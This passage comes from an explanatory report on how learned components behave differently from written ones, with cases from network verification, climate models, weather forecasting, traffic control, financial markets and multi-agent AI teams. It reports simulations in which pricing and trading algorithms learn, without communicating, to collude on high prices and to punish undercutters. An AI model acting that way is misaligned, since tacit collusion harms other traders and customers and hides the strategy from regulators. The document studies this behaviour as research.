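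It is harder to say how often these problems occur. In *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 60 studies and identified 31 types of technical debt in systems that use AI, which they connected to six safety hazards and 12 security weaknesses. Many teams have evidently had such problems, but a count of published studies cannot show what share of working systems is affected, or whether comparable systems without AI have fewer problems. Sculley and colleagues argued from experience and gave no failure rates. Arpteg and colleagues also describe a long-lived success, a neural network for valuing property that several Swedish banks had used for more than ten years.

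### What a verifier can prove

Mathematical proof could in principle replace some of the missing assurance. Formal verification tries to prove that a component has a stated property for every input in some range, which no finite set of tests can do when the range is infinite. For a network f, a set of inputs X and a desired property ψ, the aim is to prove that

ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X,

or else to find an input for which it fails.

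In theory, it can be easier to decide whether a network's behaviour has a given property than to decide this for a written program. By Rice's theorem (1953), no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Loops are a large part of the difficulty, because a program may run forever. A network made of a fixed number of ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z, always finishes, so a procedure can settle any property that consists of linear inequalities.

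The tiny network that compares billing and delivery addresses is small enough to verify by hand. If s is the sum of its two inputs, its output is

y = max(0, s) − 2 max(0, s − 1).

If each input can take any value from 0 to 1, then s lies between 0 and 2, and we can try to prove that y never exceeds 1. A quick method computes each unit's range separately. The first unit lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y must lie between −2 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove that y never exceeds 1, because the method does not account for both units depending on s. A complete method splits the problem into cases. If s is at most 1, the second unit is off and y = s. If s is more than 1, both units are on and y = 2 − s. In both cases y is between 0 and 1, which completes the proof.

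A network with n units that can each be on or off may have as many as 2ⁿ cases to check. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this verification problem is NP-complete (recounted in Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, but every known method for deciding whether one exists takes exponential time in the worst case.

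Neither theoretical result is much help in judging a particular component. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but engineers can still prove properties of many individual programs. An NP-complete problem can be easy in most cases that people care about. An AI agent that can write and run its own programs is more than a fixed network, so the guarantee that checking will finish may not apply to it.

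The annual verification competition gives a better idea of what is practical. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools in its final ranking, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13. The best tool in 2026 settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up settled 3,108, and its developers built it in two months using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

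Those percentages depend on which problems people submitted, and size is still a barrier to verification. The largest network had 138 million parameters, about a fiftieth of the number in Ant International's fraud model. The two image classifiers that used the transformer design, the basis of most language models, had only about 70,000 parameters each because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible. Vorobyov and Ilyushin identify graphics processor memory as a major practical limit. They reduced peak memory use by 34 to 39% on some networks, without changing the results, by storing the weights across two processors.

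### A proof needs something to prove

A proven property may also cover very little. Many of the competition's problems concern local robustness, which means that a network gives a picture the same label after any change below a certain size. In one set of problems, the changes correspond to moving a camera by about a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof of robustness to such changes rules out some bizarre mistakes, but it doesn't show that the network would correctly label a picture taken from across the room.

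Properties can cover much more when the inputs have a clear physical meaning. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units and takes five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft. Its developers wrote ten properties. Checking some of them originally took days or never finished, while the 2026 competition allowed about two minutes for each. In a system like this, a new version of a component could pass the same checks as the old one before anyone installed it.

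Even a verifier that could check any network instantly couldn't prove that the fraud model stops every fraud and no honest purchase, because the company has no specification of which purchases are fraudulent. The company could ask for proofs of narrower properties, such as that more purchases in the past hour never lower the score, or that the score never changes sharply when the amount changes by a cent. Repeating these proofs after every retraining would let other teams safely rely on those properties. For this model, the missing specification is the more basic obstacle. Verification becomes the main one only when people can write down what they want from a network that is too large to check.

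The 40 written rules have no specification of fraud either, because fraud is hard to define in advance. An engineer can prove that the code carries out the rules, but not that the rules catch the right people. Going back to rules wouldn't give the company a specification, but it could again change one rule and know which purchases the change could affect.

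## What happens when a learned component replaces a written one in the same system?

Climate models offer the closest thing to a controlled test of what a learned component changes. Researchers can replace one written routine with a neural network, leave the surrounding equations unchanged, and run both versions of the model from the same starting weather.

### One routine in a climate model

A climate model divides the atmosphere into grid cells that are typically about 100 km wide. It calculates the wind, temperature and humidity in each cell, but a thunderstorm is much smaller than a cell. The model therefore needs a separate routine, called a parametrization, to estimate how storms and other small-scale processes affect the cell as a whole. Brenowitz, Henn and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Climate Model Dynamics*, write the complete model as

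dxᵢ/dt = gᵢ(x, t) + f(xᵢ; θ).

Here x is the state of the whole atmosphere and xᵢ is the column of air above cell i. The term g contains the well-understood physics, such as the equations of fluid motion. The term f is the routine for small-scale processes, with adjustable numbers θ. In a conventional model, people write f by combining a simplified theory of clouds with empirical estimates. In a hybrid model, f is learned, usually from a far more detailed simulation that takes too much computing power to run for long.

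Researchers can test a learned component offline, by giving it stored atmospheric states and comparing its outputs with the stored answers, or online, by running it inside the climate model.

Brenowitz and colleagues tested two learned routines offline and online. Both were trained on the same data, but one was a neural network and the other was a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees. The network's offline predictions followed the detailed simulation more closely than the forest's at every height, but its online simulation crashed after about seven days, while the forest completed the ten-day run.

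In the same experiment, both learned versions forecast more accurately than the written one for up to five days. Over the full ten days, the written version was more robust and its global averages drifted less. Each version was run only once, and the forecast period overlapped with the training period, which may have made the learned versions look better than they are. Even so, only the network caused the system to fail, although it was the most accurate component offline.

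### How small errors feed back

In an online test, the routine's output at one time step affects its input at the next. Suppose the network heats a layer of air slightly too much. Under the equations of motion, the extra warmth makes the air rise and draw in moisture, so at the next step the network receives a column that is too warm and too wet. What happens then depends on whether the network responds with less heating or more.

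A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Let eₙ be the temperature error after n steps, b the new error that the network adds at each step, and a the factor by which the whole system multiplies the existing error:

eₙ₊₁ = a eₙ + b.

Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by a and adds a new error, b, of 0.01 °C. If a is 0.9, the system removes a tenth of the existing error at each step, so the total never exceeds b/(1 − a), or 0.1 °C. If a is 1.01, the error passes 10 °C after 241 steps, which is about five days if each step covers half an hour.

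An offline test measures b but not a, because a depends on how the network and the surrounding equations respond to each other, and stored data don't contain those responses. One network can therefore have a smaller b but a larger a than another. Brenowitz and colleagues cite an earlier mathematical analysis that traced the instability to how a network reacts to small changes when it is coupled to simplified atmospheric waves. As the errors grow, the network's own outputs can also help shift its inputs away from the distribution it was trained on.

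The error in a failing hybrid model can grow until the numbers make no physical sense and the program stops. Ordinary chaos does less harm. Two runs of a perfect climate model soon have different weather, but both still have a realistic climate.

### What happened to 2,970 networks

Results from one or two networks may be due to luck, so Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 2,970 networks in *Navigating the Noise* and ran each one inside the same climate model for up to a simulated year.

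Their model represents a planet covered by ocean, with a fixed season. In the original version, each of the 8,192 grid columns contains a small written simulation of clouds, which runs in 20-second steps while the main model runs in 30-minute steps. The networks had to replace these cloud simulations. The original version ran for more than a year to supply the training and test data, so the written component was evidently stable in this system.

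Lin and colleagues compared nine configurations of the inputs and training. For each, they trained 330 networks, randomly varying details such as the number of layers. In the standard configuration, 141 of the 330 networks (42.7%) completed the year and the rest crashed. Across the configurations, crashes were most common in the first month.

The other eight configurations each changed one thing. The results below cover the standard configuration and five of the others. Offline error is the average error in the predicted heating rate, and online error is the median temperature error among the simulations that completed the year.

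| Configuration | Offline error (°C per day) | Completed the year | Online error (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.93 | 42.7% | 3.48 |
| Absolute instead of squared error in training | 1.91 | 75.1% | 4.64 |
| No dropout | 1.85 | 28.5% | 2.51 |
| No information about the previous step | 2.50 | 10.0% | 4.28 |
| Humidity in absolute instead of relative terms | 1.96 | 16.6% | 3.61 |
| Training data from three climates | 1.93 | 70.0% | 3.24 |

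Two of these changes reduced the offline error but had opposite effects online. The first changed how training penalised errors. Training usually penalises the square of each error, so a few large mistakes count heavily. When the researchers penalised the absolute size of the error instead, many more simulations survived, but the survivors had the least accurate temperatures of any configuration. The second change removed dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network does not rely too much on any of them. The surviving simulations then became much more accurate, but fewer survived. The researchers could not explain the difference.

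An engineer looking only at the offline scores would have approved both changes. She would have seen no reason to add training data from a warmer and a colder climate, because it had no detectable effect offline. But adding that data was the only change that improved both survival and accuracy on every measure online.

Offline scores were still informative. Across all nine configurations, the rank correlation between offline and online error was about 0.55, where 1 means the two measures put the networks in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Within single configurations it ranged from 0.31 to 0.86, and in the standard one it was 0.855. Offline tests were therefore a good guide for comparing similar networks but a poor one when the training method changed, and engineers often have to choose between training methods. All these correlations exclude the simulations that crashed.

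Lin and colleagues also tried a more demanding offline test, using stored data from several climates, but its scores mostly predicted online error less well than scores from a single climate.

The experiment also shows that a configuration's crash rate remains predictable. With 330 networks per configuration, the researchers could measure that rate and say which changes raised or lowered it, but they could not use the offline score to tell whether a particular network would crash. Small samples were also misleading. The network with the smallest overall temperature bias of all 2,970 came from the configuration with absolute humidity, in which only about one in six survived. A team that had trained only that network would have recommended the wrong design. The researchers estimated that they would need about 29 networks per configuration to detect the effect of removing dropout reliably, and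 384 to detect the smallest effect they found.

### Later networks that keep running

More recent hybrid models crash much less often. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, followed up a public Kaggle competition in which about 700 teams tried to build the best network for this kind of task, judged on offline scores alone. The researchers took designs inspired by the five winning teams, plus an earlier design for comparison, and trained each in five configurations with three random seeds, for a total of 90 networks. They ran these in a model with real continents and a full treatment of cloud water, but only 384 grid columns for the whole Earth.

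Most of the 90 networks ran stably for four or five simulated years, partly because they all used a written formula that divides cloud water into liquid and ice according to temperature. Earlier work had shown that this formula improves stability.

Some results were still surprising. In one configuration, the researchers gave the networks extra inputs, such as latitude and what the atmosphere had been doing in the previous steps. Every design improved offline. Online, ConvNeXt, a type of network originally developed for images, had drifted badly without the extra inputs but produced the best temperatures of any design with them. Squeezeformer, the competition winner's design, had been stable before, but its simulations crashed within ten days when the inputs were added. In another configuration, three networks differed only in their random seed, and one crashed in the fourth year while the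 other two kept running.

The designs had very similar average errors, however. For example, all of them produced too little water vapour over the tropics. An error that appears with every design and seed is easy to predict, even if nobody has yet removed it.

A fault unrelated to learning also caused ten of the 18 simulations with extra inputs to run out of memory. The written code connecting the network to the climate model did not free memory it had finished using. Most of the ten stopped in the fifth year, so the team evaluated that configuration using four years of results.

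In *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) used a neural network to replace a different routine in the climate model ICON, the one that calculates how cloud droplets, ice, rain and snow form and turn into one another. They trained the network on 12 days of a detailed simulation in January, and the hybrid model ran for ten simulated years without crashing or drifting.

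It did so only with written limits on the network's output. The network occasionally predicted changes that would leave a grid cell with less than zero water, and without a rule against this, the simulations crashed within days. Another rule kept the predicted changes within the range found in training. The limits typically applied to fewer than 0.1% of grid points at any step, so a small share of bad predictions was enough to crash the simulation.

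Sarauer and colleagues chose the right limits by trial and error. To keep the network from creating or destroying water, they also tried forcing the total in every cell to balance. The simulation stayed stable but put clouds at the wrong heights. They left that rule out because the written routine balances water over a whole column of air, not within each cell.

They conclude that offline skill alone is not a good measure of stability, but their own figures suggest something more specific. They varied the amount of training data and the size of the network, and recorded how long each version ran:

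| Offline score (R²; 1 is perfect) | Time before instability |
|---|---|
| 0.674 | 5 days |
| 0.681 | 2 months |
| 0.694 | 4 months |
| 0.702 | 9 months |
| 0.713 | 2 years |
| 0.722 | 1.3 years |
| 0.733 | 6 years |
| 0.742 | at least 10 years |

With one exception, a better offline score went with a longer run, so the ranking was informative, as it was within most of the configurations in *Navigating the Noise*. But the researchers had to run the whole system to find out that the simulation would fail after four months with a score of 0.69 and last a decade with 0.74.

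The ten-year simulation with the network did not reproduce the average climate more accurately than the one with the written routine. Surface temperatures were nearly the same in both and close to observations. Clouds covered 68.5% of the sky with the network and 64.4% with the written routine, against an observed 63.5%, and the network also got their geographical pattern wrong. The simulation with the network took three times as long to run. The gain so far is that a network can do this job for a simulated decade.

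### Falling back on the written routine

A hybrid model doesn't have to choose between the two components. Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Training Data*, trained a network to estimate the effects of storms and also to predict how large its own error would be. They ran it in ICON alongside the usual written routine and mixed the two outputs:

output = λ × network + (1 − λ) × written routine.

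The weight λ depends on how the predicted error compares with those in a set of test cases. In the most closely analysed version, λ is 1 if the predicted error is among the lowest 10% and 0 if it is above the 60th percentile, and it falls linearly between those points.

Over a simulated year, the mixture's distribution of rainfall by latitude had a typical error of 0.387 mm a day, compared with 0.491 for the written routine and 0.600 for a network alone. These figures probably overstate the mixture's advantage, because the researchers tried many mixtures and chose the one with the lowest error on this same measure. Also, only the network in the mixture had learned to satisfy physical conservation laws.

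The weight λ also helps people who oversee such a system, because it shows where the model relies on the network and where it relies on the written routine. The written routine took over more often in the moist, unstable air of the tropics, where storms are most common and hardest to predict.

The error estimate is also learned, so it may be wrong in unfamiliar conditions. The average weight λ would have been 0.35 if conditions in ICON had matched the test cases, but it was about 0.67. Heuer and colleagues attribute the gap to a considerable distribution shift, since the network had learned from a different climate model. The predicted errors were thus lower in the unfamiliar model than in the familiar one, whereas a good warning signal would rise in unfamiliar conditions. The conditions in ICON may have been easier, or the error estimate may have been overconfident, and the average weight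 is consistent with both.

### Is learning the cause?

The crashes began when researchers replaced a written component with a learned one, which seems to support the difference view, but not all learned components cause crashes. In *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection*, O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018) trained a random forest to copy a written storm routine, then replaced the original with it in the same climate model. The model ran stably for 1,600 simulated days and reproduced the climate accurately, including extreme rainfall.

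This is probably because a forest's outputs are bounded. Each prediction is an average of outputs in the training data, so it can never exceed the largest of them. Suppose a forest and a network both learn that the output is twice the input, from examples between 0 and 5. Given an input of 100, the forest predicts about 10, while the network may well continue the line and predict 200. In a feedback loop, the network's prediction can make the next input even more extreme. Averaging also prevents negative rainfall predictions, and if energy balances in every training example, it also balances in the average.

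Neural networks can also be stable. *Use of neural networks for stable, accurate and physically consistent parameterization* (Yuval, O'Gorman and Hill, 2020) describes a stable network and compares it with a random forest. The network was better on every variable offline, but the two performed about equally well online. In *climt-paraformer* (Wang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026), a network that copies a written storm routine ran for ten years, though only in a model of a single column of air, where errors cannot spread to neighbouring columns. Even there, rainfall differed noticeably between the offline and online tests.

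Most of the unstable networks had unbounded output and were trained in a way that ignored the feedback loop. Both are common in machine learning, but neither is essential to it. A written formula with unbounded output could also fail on inputs outside the range its author had in mind, but the author might notice the danger by reading the formula. In *Navigating the Noise*, the researchers had to run their networks to find out which ones would crash.

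Errors in a learned component can be harder to notice if they never cause a crash. When O'Gorman and Dwyer trained their random forest only on today's climate and then warmed the simulated planet by 7 °C, the model kept running but got the changes in climate wrong. Training only on the warm climate worked for both climates, because the middle latitudes of a warm planet resemble the tropics of a cooler one.

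Heuer and colleagues point out that developers have adjusted the rest of ICON over the years to work well with its written routines, so any new component starts at a disadvantage. The climate model's stability also depends on its written parts working together. When the same team switched off other written routines, for cloud water or for vertical mixing, the simulations became unstable almost immediately. Removing a written component can apparently cause a crash as quickly as adding a learned one that performs badly.

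Written routines can also hide errors, since an adjustment in one may cancel out a mistake in another, as Lenhard and Winsberg warned. Sarauer and colleagues built a network that removed two of the numbers developers adjust in this way, which leaves fewer adjustments that could mask a mistake. One number controlled how readily cloud droplets turn into rain, and the other controlled how fast ice crystals fall.

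The swap did not end the problem. The team had to readjust the remaining numbers afterward, and they suspect that the new values partly make up for the network's excess cloud. The readjusted hybrid matched January observations as well as the written version did, but its mismatch in July was more than twice as large, perhaps because all its training data came from January. Readjusting also makes these experiments less well controlled, because it changes some of the numbers in the surrounding equations, even though the equations themselves stay the same.

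The climate experiments support the difference view on one point. Networks that passed their own tests caused failures that written routines in the same position did not, and nobody could foresee which networks would cause them. The experiments give less support to the idea that this difference is permanent, because researchers have prevented most of the crashes with better training and a few written limits. The remaining errors are in the average climate, and written routines have such errors too.

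### Learned weather forecasts

In weather forecasting, learned models have replaced much more than one routine, often with better results. Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* describes how quickly this happened. In 2021, Weyn and colleagues combined 32 networks built with almost no scientific knowledge of the weather, and their forecasts were only slightly worse than a leading physical model's. By 2024, learned models from Price and colleagues outperformed traditional ones.

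The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put a learned model called AIFS into regular service in February 2025, alongside its physical model. The centre reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures, including predictions of tropical cyclone tracks.

These models also feed their outputs back into themselves, but there is less reason to expect the same instability. A typical learned weather model moves forward six hours at a time, so a ten-day forecast takes only 40 steps, whereas the networks in *Navigating the Noise* had to remain stable for 17,520. Developers also commonly train weather models over several steps in a row, which penalises errors that grow. And because the network calculates the whole forecast, there is no separate set of equations for it to destabilise.

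Here the gain does come from learning, because AIFS and the physical model start from the same estimate of the current weather and differ mainly in how they calculate what comes next. AIFS still relies heavily on physics, because forecasters produce that starting estimate by combining observations with a physical model, and the training data come from a similar process.

Learned weather models are more accurate on average, but not for every kind of event. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared leading learned models with the European centre's physical model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physical model did better, and the learned ones tended to underestimate how often records would be broken and by how much. A forecaster who switches entirely to a learned model may therefore predict ordinary days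 better but be surprised more often by the most damaging events.

### Calming traffic jams

Adding an automated component can also make a system steadier. On a busy road with no AI involved, a feedback loop among drivers can cause stop-and-go waves. One driver brakes a little, the next brakes harder, and the wave travels backwards through the traffic, even without an accident or a narrow stretch of road.

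In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2018), Stern, Cui and colleagues had more than 20 cars drive around a circular track, where stop-and-go waves formed reliably. To remove the waves, they let a computer control the speed of one car. It drove close to the average speed of the traffic instead of rushing to close every gap, which let the waves die out. Fuel use across all the cars fell by up to about 40%. The controller followed rules that engineers had written, so none of the gain came from learning.

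In November 2022, the CIRCLES Consortium tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville, with 100 automated cars in the morning rush hour. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang et al., 2024) describes the learned controllers from this test. The controllers learned by trial and error in a simulation based on traffic recorded on the same motorway. Their only inputs were the car's own speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between the two cars. In simulation, they reduced energy use by up to about 20% when fewer than 5% of the cars used them.

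The effect on the real motorway is harder to measure, because traffic changes from day to day and other drivers can cut in front of the controlled cars. The ring-road result also makes it hard to attribute any benefit to learning, since a hand-written controller had already calmed the same kind of wave. Learning may have helped the engineers find a controller that copes with lane changes and real drivers. To find out, they would need to switch the same cars at random between the learned controller and the best written one.

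## What happens when many learned components interact?

Each hybrid climate model contained one learned routine surrounded by equations. In a financial market, many firms run programs that react to prices, and each program's trades change the prices the others react to. Firms automated much of this trading with written rules before they used learned traders, so markets show what interacting programs can do without learning.

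### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and rebounded within 36 minutes. *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) reports that the Dow Jones index fell about 9%. The two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length and add their own analysis of trading records.

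The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors were already nervous about economic news from Europe, and sellers were struggling to find buyers, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010). At 2:32 pm New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

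High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, were among the first buyers. But they and the other short-term traders never held more than 6,000 contracts in total. When their programs reached their limits, they sold, often to one another, which raised trading volume. The fund's program then sold faster because its target depended on volume.

*Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process* (2013) reconstructs this loop mathematically. In a simplified version, let sₜ be the number of contracts the program sells in minute t, B the volume that has nothing to do with the program, and k the number of contracts that change hands for each one it sells. Then

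sₜ₊₁ = 0.09(B + k sₜ).

This has the same form as the growing error in a hybrid climate model. If k is 1, the program's sales settle at about 10% of B, and if k is 10, at 90%. If k is above about 11, sales keep growing until the program runs out of contracts. The fund knew its own rule, but k depended on other firms' programs, which the fund could not see.

The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By then, traders were offering to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At 2:45:28 the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, and the price then steadied and began to recover. CME Group, which runs the exchange, points out that shares kept falling in the stock market, which had no such safeguard. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or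 below their 2:40 level.

Fixed rules and limits are enough to explain the loop without any learning, although some firms may have fitted parts of their programs to past data. The fast programs didn't have to behave unusually either. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders' buying and selling followed price changes in much the same way during the fall as on the three previous days.

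The market recovered after the five-second trading pause, which gave buyers time to respond without changing any trader's rules. This suggests that speed and coupling mattered. A simulation in *Rock around the Clock* (2014) also suggests that speed matters. Flash crashes, defined as falls of at least 5% that reversed within 30 minutes, occurred only when the market included high-frequency traders.

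### Algorithms that learned to keep prices high

Learned traders can also develop strategies that nobody gave them. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues had pricing algorithms set prices for competing sellers in a simulated market. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how the algorithms learned, without communicating, to charge more than the competitive price and to punish any seller that undercut the others.

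It was unclear how quickly pricing algorithms could learn to collude. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested a newer learning method with two identical sellers, each of which observed only market prices and its own profits. The algorithms could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds of pricing, which would take 137 years at one round a day or about five weeks at one a minute. In 36% of the simulations, the algorithms learned to punish a one-round price cut strongly enough to make it unprofitable.

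Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied the same question in financial markets in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. In their simulation, a few speculators know what an asset is worth. Other traders buy and sell at random, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the total orders. If the speculators all trade heavily on their information, the price moves against them. They would earn more if they all traded less, but each could then gain by trading more than the others.

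Each speculator is a learning algorithm with a table of values, one for every possible order in every situation. After each trade it updates one entry:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + discounted value of the best next order).

Here α is 0.01, so each new experience counts for 1%. The algorithm usually places the order with the highest value. It sometimes tries a random order instead, but less and less often.

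Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each setting and measured profits on a scale from 0, for speculators who compete fully, to 1, for a perfect cartel. Average profits were well above 0 at every level of random trading they tried. The algorithms reached these profits in two different ways.

When there is little random trading, the price shows whether someone has traded too heavily. The algorithms learned to hold back while prices moved moderately and to trade aggressively after a large move. The aggressive trading punished everyone, which discouraged heavy trading.

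With a lot of random trading, the algorithms traded cautiously because of a learning error that Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Suppose a bold order earns 10 on average and a cautious one earns 9, and the table has both values right. Then one bold order happens to lose 200. If we ignore future profits, the table's value for bold orders drops to 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 200 = 7.9. The algorithm switches to cautious orders and rarely tries a bold one again, so the error remains. A lucky gain of 220 would raise the value to 12.1, but the algorithm would keep placing bold orders, and their results would bring the value back towards 10. The algorithms all profit when they all become too cautious.

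In both cases, the market suffered. Trading became more expensive for others, and prices reflected the asset's true value less accurately.

The experiment compares learned traders with a theoretical competitive market, so it does not show that they collude more than people do. Dou and colleagues cite evidence of collusion in real financial markets, although earlier research suggests that people usually need to communicate to sustain it. A programmer could also write a rule that punishes competitors, but a regulator could find that rule in the code, whereas the learned tables contain no instruction to collude.

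The overall outcome was still fairly predictable. When investors who ignore short-term news had a strong presence in the market, nearly every simulation ended in punishment strategies if random trading was low and in excessive caution if it was high, as theory suggested. Someone who knew the market conditions could have forecast high profits without being able to read either strategy from the tables.

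According to an earlier version of the paper, all the speculators used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues think this helps collusion but isn't necessary for it, and they note that real firms may end up with similar algorithms by buying from the same supplier. Some of the effect may therefore come from the speculators' similarity as well as from learning.

### Language models that follow the crowd less

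Language-model traders have a more natural baseline, because researchers can give them experiments that people have already done. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a 2009 study of 32 finance professionals, this time with four language models, all now several generations old. Participants received private clues about an asset's value, could see previous trades, and decided how to trade.

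| | Language models | Finance professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions based on the private clue | 61–97% | 46–51% |
| Decisions that disregarded the clue and relied on others' trades | 0–9% | about 20% |

The ranges cover different versions of the experiment. When the models did disregard their clues, they traded against the crowd instead of following it. This suggests they could make price bubbles less likely. But other people's trades can contain useful information, and the models relied too much on their own clues. When the researchers explained how to maximise profit, the models followed others more often, though still not readily.

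The models' behaviour also depended on which colours served as clues, which should not have mattered. The models did well when green meant that the asset was probably valuable and red meant that it probably was not, but they made very few rational decisions when Hansen and Lee reversed the colours. A written trading rule would have worked the same way with either colour scheme.

Experiments with simulated markets containing only AI traders have given mixed results. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models generally kept prices near the asset's fundamental value, and bubbles were weaker than is common among human traders. One exception was GPT-3.5, which inflated prices without a clear crash. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), however, reports human-like behaviour and suggests that models learn it from text written by people.

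Traders who herd less may still not act independently. If a thousand traders use models that misread a company's accounts in the same way, they will all make the same bad trade without copying one another. Hansen and Lee deliberately left this possibility aside.

### When mistakes do not cancel out

A market price can be more accurate than most of the traders who set it, because their separate mistakes partly cancel. Suppose n traders each misjudge an asset's value by an error with variance σ² (the square of its typical size), and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

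σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not. If ρ is 0, the spread of the average falls as 1/√n, as it did for the independent cloud customers. Even a small correlation stops this:

| Number of traders | Spread of the average, compared with one trader (ρ = 0) | The same with ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 38% |
| 100 | 10% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 22% |

When ρ is 0.05, the spread never falls below about 22% of one trader's, so however many traders there are, it is never smaller than it would be with 20 independent ones. A correlation of 0.05 would be hard to notice when comparing only two traders.

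Several studies have measured how often language models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. On a question with four options, two models guessing at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right about 98% of the time.

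*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one of these questions, and 36 did on six others. If the models had chosen at random, typically only about 23% would have picked the most popular wrong answer. Some of the agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since models that all gave the correct answer would then be marked wrong together.

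These agreement rates measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong. This is different from ρ, so the rates cannot be used directly in the formula. They do show that using several models may add less protection than you would expect from the number of models.

Part of the problem comes from shared suppliers. If a hundred banks install the same hand-written program, they also install the same bugs. Buying from different suppliers is the obvious remedy, but it may work less well for language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The companies had announced no direct relationship between the models. An undisclosed connection could explain such a high figure, in which case customers could share a supplier without knowing it.

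The same study found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. As models improve, the remaining mistakes may therefore be harder to catch by checking with a second model. People who read the same news also share mistakes, as do programmers who learned the same methods, so a fair comparison of people and models would need to measure how correlated each group's errors are on the same tasks.

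### Teams of AI agents

Unlike traders, who affect one another through prices, AI agents in a team exchange messages and often divide up a single task. One agent may catch another's error or build on it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and structure. Every version had the same tools and prompts and a matched computing budget.

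On a financial analysis task, teams with a central coordinator raised the average score from 0.349 for a single agent to 0.631 (80.8%). The agents could study regulatory news, company filings and business operations separately, and the coordinator combined their findings. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. Teams whose agents worked separately and had their answers joined without comparison did worst, scoring 70% lower. Across all tasks, teams scored on average 0.3% lower than single agents.

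The paper also reports that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams of separate agents and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate extra work from the records of each run. The failure rate rose much less, from about 53% of tasks for single agents to 63% for teams of separate agents, a ratio of 1.2. After the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, their measure of error growth had no statistically significant relationship with performance.

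When one AI agent coordinates a team of worker agents, it can catch their errors, but its own errors reach the whole team. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted errors in either the coordinator or one of the workers. In teams built with the software LangGraph, an error in the coordinator made the whole team fail every time. An error in a worker spread only if the coordinator accepted it.

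Extra routes for information can help a system cope with faults. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) disrupted messages in three kinds of team. A flat structure coped better than a chain or a hierarchy when the fault affected the handover of evidence, because the evidence could also travel by another branch. When the fault came earlier, in the request for the evidence, success rates differed by no more than 0.5%, because there was no evidence yet to send by the other branch. Search engines get a similar benefit without any learning when they resend a slow request to a second server.

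But adding agents that talk to one another is not a reliable safeguard. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) notes that debates between agents do not consistently beat simple voting, and that communication links their failures. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical AI, says that resilience depends on a team's structure rather than on each agent's accuracy. That seems too strong, since Kim and colleagues found that more capable models did better in every structure.

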